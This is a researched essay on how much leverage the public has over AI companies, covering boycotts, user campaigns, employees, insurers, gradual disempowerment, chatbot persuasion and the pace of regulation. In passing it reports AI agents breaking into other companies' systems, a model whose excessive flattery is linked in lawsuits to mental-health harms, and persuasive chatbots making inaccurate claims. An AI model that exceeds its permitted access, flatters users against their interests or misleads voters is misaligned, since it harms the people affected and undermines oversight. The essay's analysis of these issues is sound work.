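Boycotts that reach the newspapers succeed fairly often. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. The rate for all boycotts must be lower, since most never get into a national newspaper.

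Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and the attention mattered more if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference. King tested the effect of sales declines before the boycott, not losses caused by the boycott itself, so this doesn't prove that companies ignore those losses.

Other evidence suggests that most boycotts barely affect sales. One reason, according to King in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, is that the boycotters may never have been customers, like the animal-rights activists who boycott KFC. In a study of more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020, Danye Wang and two colleagues tracked shop visits and card payments after bad news about a company's social or environmental conduct. Shops often lost less than one visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal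 within six weeks, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026).

Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell found larger and longer-lasting effects when they looked at each side of a controversy separately. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Consuming Values* (2026) summarises their study of 116 cases in which a company took a public position on a divisive issue such as abortion. When a quarter of consumers had heard about the position, supporters spent about 19% more at the company that month and opponents about 12% less. Both effects were still partly present a year later, but total revenue rose by only about 3%. The two studies are compatible, because a shop can lose some customers and gain others with little change in total sales. The 19% and 12% figures are for political donors, who probably care more about such disputes than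 most shoppers do.

In 2020, for example, the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded by buying more Goya products. Sales rose by 22% for two weeks, but the increase was gone after three, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Only about 7% of American households had been buying Goya regularly, so far more people could start buying it than could stop.

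Some boycotts hurt sales. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) report in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott One Year Later* that Bud Light's sales fell by 28% in the three months after the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer in 2023. They suggest that a brand is more vulnerable to a boycott when customers can easily find a substitute and when other people can see what they buy. Casual users can easily replace one chatbot with another, but hardly anyone sees which one they use.

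Investors may react to a boycott even when shoppers don't. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) examined 177 boycotted companies and found that their share prices fell by an average of about half a percent more than expected when the boycott began. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $5 billion. Boycotts by large organisations received over ten times as much further newspaper coverage as those by informal groups, and celebrity support also increased coverage. A boycott can also reduce a company's political influence, because politicians return more of its donations.

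This research mostly covers shops and consumer brands, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Many boycotts divide the public, whereas large majorities want AI companies to be more careful. A boycott over AI safety might therefore prompt fewer people to buy from the company in its defence. But in *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), the marketing professor Yakov Bart says that boycotts often fail against companies with a lot of market power, which would include OpenAI.

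### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, ChatGPT users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days of its removal. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post saying GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes. Other users cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

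By that Sunday, three days after the change, Altman had promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had misjudged how strongly users felt about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

The protest may have involved few people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August, posted by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned private disappointment into a protest about users' rights, though the posts alone can't prove what caused the protest.

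These users had the advantages Hirschman describes. They were loyal enough to complain, they could credibly threaten to leave, and they asked for something specific. OpenAI could also grant the request easily because it still had the model.

The victory lasted six months and was incomplete. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some people could therefore select GPT-4o but not use it for the conversations they valued most. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A petition to keep it gathered over 20,000 signatures, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and university customers could keep using the model in their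 own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had some 250 million daily users on phones alone around that time, so that could be about 250,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

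The protest probably had a more lasting effect on later models, which kept some of what users had liked about GPT-4o after they lost access to it. OpenAI said the complaints had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then announced its own deal to supply classified systems. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

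Many people did remove ChatGPT from their phones. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American users removed the app about four times as often as the day before, and downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store. Spending on subscriptions inside the Claude app rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday.

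These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but use may normally be lower on weekends, and the number was soon only 2% below the previous week's. Worldwide, ChatGPT gained users on the Monday. Claude's daily users in the United States grew by roughly 27% over three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Even if Claude had grown that fast everywhere and every new user had left ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost less than half a percent of its mobile audience.

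Claude had also begun to rise in the app rankings before the dispute peaked. It was 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, according to Lee's figures. The last 20 places are much the hardest to climb, however, because the most popular apps get far more downloads. Removals of ChatGPT later fell back close to their average, and in May ChatGPT still had more than four times Claude's share of the assistant market.

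OpenAI kept the contract, but within days Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added terms against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Pressure from customers may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI's own staff were objecting too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's demands.

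The campaign may have mattered more as a reward for Anthropic. The Pentagon contract Anthropic put at risk was worth up to $200 million over two years. About 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount in that time. A company can better afford to keep its principles if it expects them to attract paying customers. Still, subscriptions wouldn't make up for every business customer that a supply-chain designation might drive away.

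### Copilot in Windows

Microsoft backed down twice over AI features in Windows, though there was no organised boycott. In 2024 it announced Recall, which regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen. Users and security researchers objected, and Microsoft delayed the feature by a year to deal with security and privacy flaws, according to Windows Central's *You won*. When Recall returned, it was off by default.

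Users then complained about the Copilot buttons that Microsoft was adding to simple programs such as Notepad. On 20 March 2026, the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, promised fewer disruptions. By early May, Microsoft had started removing the buttons from Windows apps and was phasing out Copilot on its Xbox consoles, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026).

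Microsoft removed less than those headlines imply. TechYes' *Microsoft removing copilot windows 11 buttons* (2026) reports that in a test version of Windows, the Copilot button disappeared from the screenshot tool, but in Notepad a "writing tools" menu replaced it and the AI functions stayed. The change gave people who disliked the clutter much of what they wanted, but it didn't help those who didn't want AI in Notepad. King warns that companies can easily water down campaigners' demands and finds that campaigns do better when governments and advocates work together, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Business Socially Responsible?*

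Companies sometimes withdraw AI features for reasons unrelated to complaints. In April 2026, Microsoft removed Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for people using its free workplace chat service, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. Customers with a paid Copilot licence kept it. Microsoft was probably hoping that free users who liked Copilot would pay for it.

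### When customers want what the public fears

| | GPT-4o | QuitGPT | Copilot in Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users wanted | The old model back | No Pentagon deal on OpenAI's terms | Less AI in everyday programs |
| What they did | Complained, petitioned, sometimes cancelled | Removed the app, cancelled, moved to Claude | Mostly complained |
| What the company changed | Restored the model within days | Added limits on surveillance | Removed or renamed some buttons |
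| What lasted | Warmer successors, but not the model | The contract and most of the users | AI functions in Notepad, and Recall as an option |

The GPT-4o users won the quickest and most complete concession, although they probably had less public support than the other two groups. They wanted more of a product that critics considered dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (OECD, 2026) reports that by the time OpenAI retired the model, eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD page, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the retirement to these harms, while OpenAI cited low use and better replacements. Both could have contributed.

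Users' attachment to the model may have been part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attentive can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. If that happened here, the complaints came partly from the product's design. But many users had ordinary reasons to object, such as losing a tool they relied on for work, and adults can reasonably want to choose for themselves.

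The main polls didn't cover GPT-4o. But most Americans want more regulation of AI, and few expect it to be good for children's safety, so they would probably have put safety ahead of keeping a particular model available. They had little reason to write to OpenAI about a model they had never chosen. The people with the strongest complaints had often stopped being customers or had died, and their families went to court. The market pressure came from people who loved the product, which is a serious problem for the theory that such pressure keeps AI close to what the public wants.

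### Employees

Employees can put more pressure on an AI company than its customers can. They know how a model behaved in testing, and a laboratory would struggle to replace its best researchers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But these employees were trying to save their chief executive and their company, in which many were about to sell shares, and were not acting on behalf of the public.

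In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* offers a test of whether employees represent the public. It asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into at least two other companies' systems (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and 1,324 a few days later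 (Willison, 2026).

The signatories shared the public's worry but asked only for the ability to slow down later, whereas most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. The signatories also know much more than most voters about what could go wrong, so legislators may take their warning more seriously than a poll.

The letter is weak evidence that employees can force a company to act, because their employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI also endorsed the idea, but placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". The signatories asked the government to act partly because a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. They were in much the same position as Ana and Ben, who would each be better off under a rule that bound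 them both. A harder test would be a letter asking one company to delay a profitable model, from researchers who said they would resign if it refused.

### Investors, insurers and large customers

Investors share the public's interests when harming people costs the company money. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015) found that boycotts and protests were associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perceptions of risk. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may therefore worry investors more than the QuitGPT boycott did. But investors also gain from unpopular products that are profitable, and some investors have little power over the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him on AI.

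Insurers have a more direct reason to prevent accidents, since they pay for them. They can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company that can't insure its use of a chatbot may demand guarantees from the developer or decide not to use it.

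Insurance works poorly for the largest risks, because no company can pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but victims could expect to recover at most $100 million a year from the company. A premium based on that amount would reflect only a fiftieth of the expected damage. Insurers also have no reason to charge for harm that nobody can sue over, such as a gradual loss of privacy.

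Large business customers can use both exit and voice. Hirschman expected voice to work best where a few buyers account for much of a company's sales, and in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for most of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These customers can ask for an audit and get a reply. Their demands match the public's when they want reliable models and data kept confidential, as a hospital might, but not when they want software that monitors their own staff more closely.

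The Pentagon was a large customer too, and it wanted fewer restrictions on AI. Its leaders answer to an elected president, so they could argue that they represented the public better than the people deleting ChatGPT did. But voters chose that president based on many other issues, and few of them were probably thinking about what an AI company should refuse to do for the military.

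## Whether voters and consumers will keep their leverage

Politicians listen to voters because they need votes, and companies listen to customers because they need revenue. Premise 9 is that as AI spreads, people will still be able to withhold something that politicians and companies need. Past evidence can't settle whether this premise is true, because nearly all of it comes from a world where people do most of the work and form their opinions mainly by listening to other people.

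### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues make the best-known case against premise 9 in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most stories about losing control of AI involve a sudden takeover by a hostile system. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss that nobody plans, in which each company or ministry simply replaces people with AI that does the job better. Their argument has roughly six steps:

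1. Economies and states serve people's interests tolerably well today.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey.
3. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them.
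5. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their growing profits on influencing laws and opinion.
6. The loss could become permanent.

A government that lets its schools decay will collect less tax in twenty years, because its former pupils will earn less. If most of its revenue came from taxing data centres, bad schools would reduce that revenue very little. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, told Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

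The second step has some historical support. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid a revolution. But a right may last for different reasons than the ones it was granted for, and few politicians today support universal suffrage because they fear revolution. Von Knebel is more pessimistic in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), arguing that modern democracy depends on an unusual set of conditions that may not hold in future.

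The third step is a forecast. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* summarises evidence that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. This shows that people haven't lost their economic leverage yet, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all work, the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

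The fifth step has drawn the sharpest criticism from a social scientist, Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in this argument every change makes the next one worse and nobody organises to stop it. In real societies, a technology that hurts people provokes opposition, which can slow or redirect it. The votes against data centres are a good example, since the industry's growth created its opponents. But those voters live in an economy that still needs them, so their votes can't show what opposition would achieve once the economy no longer needs them.

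The sixth step has the least evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation isn't enough to establish it, because people must also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Nothing that has happened so far comes close to showing that.

### The comparison with oil states

The fourth step, from less need to less responsiveness, is the one that researchers can compare with existing countries. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine look at governments that live mainly on oil or minerals rather than on taxes from their citizens' work. They argue that such governments gain little by educating people or keeping them healthy, and often don't bother. AI could put every government in that position, with computing power in place of oil.

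Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grow to shares like those of oil in these countries, they think the "intelligence curse" has begun.

But countries with similar resources treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources, and each had a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI companies on the tokens their models process, is therefore wrong to cite Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and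 Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers of oil states share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear.

Norway is a more relevant example for the United States or Germany, because it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Simon Lermen, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

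If existing democracies mostly survive oil wealth, the comparison with oil-rich states is more favorable to premise 9 than Drago and Laine suggest. But it offers limited reassurance, because even Norway needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, and no country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people's work.

### Votes, pensions and taxes

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Pensioners also vote at high rates. In the 2020 US presidential election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

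The simplest objection to gradual disempowerment is that pensioners no longer work but keep their benefits because they vote. This objection is strong as long as elections decide who governs. Its weakness is that pensioners have other sources of power. Many own homes and shares, and most can say that they paid for their benefits while they worked. Younger people also tolerate the cost because they expect to be old one day. A population living entirely on benefits it never paid for would have votes but none of these other sources of power.

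People without wages could still have money to spend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that someone has to own the AI systems and the buildings they run in. By default the owners will be people, and governments can tax their income and distribute the revenue.

A hypothetical example shows how much this would preserve. Suppose a country has 100 people and a total income of $100. Wages make up $60, divided equally, and the other $40 goes to the ten people who own all the capital. AI then raises total income to $500, all of which goes to the ten owners. The government taxes that income at 20% and divides the revenue equally among all 100 people.

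| | Before AI | After AI, with a 20% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $500 |
| Income of each non-owner | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| The 90 non-owners' share of all income | 54% | 18% |

The ninety are better off, but their share of the penny votes has fallen by two-thirds, so companies would have more reason than before to make what the ten owners want. If t is the tax rate, the ninety receive a share of 0.9t, so keeping their old 54% would require a 60% tax. According to the reply, taxing AI systems' earnings at more than 50% would be easy. That would depend on how much power the owners had when the tax came up for a vote. *Position* argues for passing such a tax early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

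The reply accepts much of the rest of the argument, including that states may lose their reason to put citizens first. It expects power to pass to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. But it denies that this group would also lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted. It guesses that, in that case, extreme concentration of power is ten times more likely than everyone losing power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores a future in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

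Whether a few people keep control matters enormously for humanity's survival but hardly at all for premise 9, because the public would have lost its leverage either way. In reply to critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author has pointed out that companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Systems that faithfully serve those organisations may not serve the public, because the organisations serve people less well than they appear to. The evidence on lobbying and market concentration gives this argument some support.

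The reply's other main point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People could use the votes they still had to stop their influence from shrinking further. That works only if they notice the decline and act before it is too hard to undo.

### What chatbots do to opinion

So far, politicians and companies have either responded to public opinion or ignored it, but AI could also change that opinion. If chatbots persuaded most people to stop worrying about AI, policy would match public opinion even though the public had not controlled the policy.

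Two large studies published on 4 December 2025 tested how well chatbots change political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had British adults chat with one of 19 models, which argued for one side of a political issue. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming national election. Both studies assigned people to conversations at random and measured changes in their views on a scale from 0 to 100.

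| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 in Britain | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland |
| Subject | 707 political issues | Candidates for national office |
| Effect | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 with the most persuasive set-up | US: 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters. Canada and Poland: about 10 points among opponents |
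| Effect remaining after a month | 36–42%, for one model | About a third |

These are large effects for a few minutes of text. The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for television advertisements in earlier presidential elections. US voters' opinions of the candidates were unusually fixed in 2024, which may be why the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that chatbots also beat skilled human persuaders.

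The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to each person added very little. Hackenburg and colleagues made models up to 51% more persuasive with extra training and up to 27% more persuasive by changing their instructions. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with information.

The same changes made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and estimated that about 16% were inaccurate in a typical conversation, compared with 30% in the most persuasive set-up. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models were equally persuasive when their claims were true, so the false claims may not explain the persuasion. A model instructed to keep producing facts may run out of true ones. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues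 studied, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

Persuasion is much harder in a real election than in the experiment. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. They had also agreed to take part, while most voters would close the window. If a campaign got 5% of likely Trump voters to have such a conversation a month before the election, a third of the 3.9-point effect, or 1.3 points, would remain among them by polling day. Averaged across all likely Trump voters, that is less than 0.07 points.

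A company with a billion users already has an audience, so the greater risk may come from popular chatbots' ordinary answers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed at once because the answers were so strange. A slight bias toward one side in answers about AI regulation would be much harder to notice. Neither of the 2025 studies looked for this kind of bias in commercial products, so it remains only a possibility.

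Chatbots could also give voters more leverage. Few people have time to read the details of a bill, but a chatbot can explain them in seconds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. This would help most if people could trust the system, but again, ordinary users can't check whether it is trustworthy. It might also send legislators so many well-written letters that they stop treating letters as a sign that anyone cares.

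### AI-made campaign advertisements

In the 2026 midterms, campaigns used AI mostly to make ordinary advertisements. Few of these were about AI, and they are separate from the advertisements that the AI industry's super PACs paid for. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large because campaigns spent very little in 2024, at most about $62,000.

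Spending on AI-generated political ads came late. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted $80 million by early October, or about $470,000 per ad. Two weeks later, Rogelberg (2026) reported $137 million in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

These sums show how widely campaigns distributed the advertisements, but not whether they worked. Most of the money presumably went on airtime and online placement, which a conventional advertisement would also have needed. To measure the effect of AI, a researcher would have to show some voters the AI version and others a version made by people, then compare how they voted. Even good advertisements have little effect. In 2016, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 people and found small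 effects on how they rated the candidates and how they meant to vote, whatever the message or the audience.

The election results don't show that the advertisements failed, either. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. Without the deepfakes, he might have won by more, or by less if they had made voters sympathise with him. The Republicans' losses elsewhere don't prove much, given the national swing against them.

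Javaid's radio report, *Postmortem of AI ads*, says that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such targeting will add less than the companies selling it might claim.

The advertisements are better evidence about policy than about persuasion. The polls showed that most people want labels on deepfakes, yet Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one study carried no disclosure. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there was no federal regulation of AI in politics. Not every AI-made video is a deepfake, but candidates were widely using AI without telling the voters they depend on.

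### Laws and model releases

State and federal policy follows public opinion slowly, over years or decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. In California, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in February 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In those 23 months, Anthropic alone released Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, or about one major model every four months.

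The European Union took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during negotiations. By the time the Act entered into force in August 2024, OpenAI had also released GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were later postponed and will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

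A law that passes slowly can still be current when it takes effect. California and the EU both define the largest models by the computing used to train them, so their rules also cover models developed after the rules were written. Delay does the most harm when companies and their customers have already done something that is hard to undo.

David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing it has become expensive. Suppose that undoing some use of AI would cost c today and that the cost grows by a fraction g each year as more organisations come to depend on it. If the public thinks undoing it is worth V, the time left before it costs too much is

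T = ln(V / c) / ln(1 + g)

With V at $5 billion, c at $1 billion and growth of 60% a year, T is about 3.4 years. A law would arrive in time if it took two years but not if it took four. If the public came to care twice as much, V would rise to $10 billion, but T would increase by only about a year and a half.

Some AI deployments are harder to reverse than others. A company can remove a chatbot from a toy within days. A hospital that has laid off its medical secretaries would need months to rehire and train them, and a town can't easily get rid of a data centre it has let a company build. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The public therefore has the least time to act on open-weight releases, which are also among the decisions voters hear least about.

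Governments can move much faster when they already have the power they need. Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object to its training on their data. California requires permits for driverless taxis, and it suspended Cruise's 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. No American regulator has a comparable permit to take away from the developer of a frontier model.
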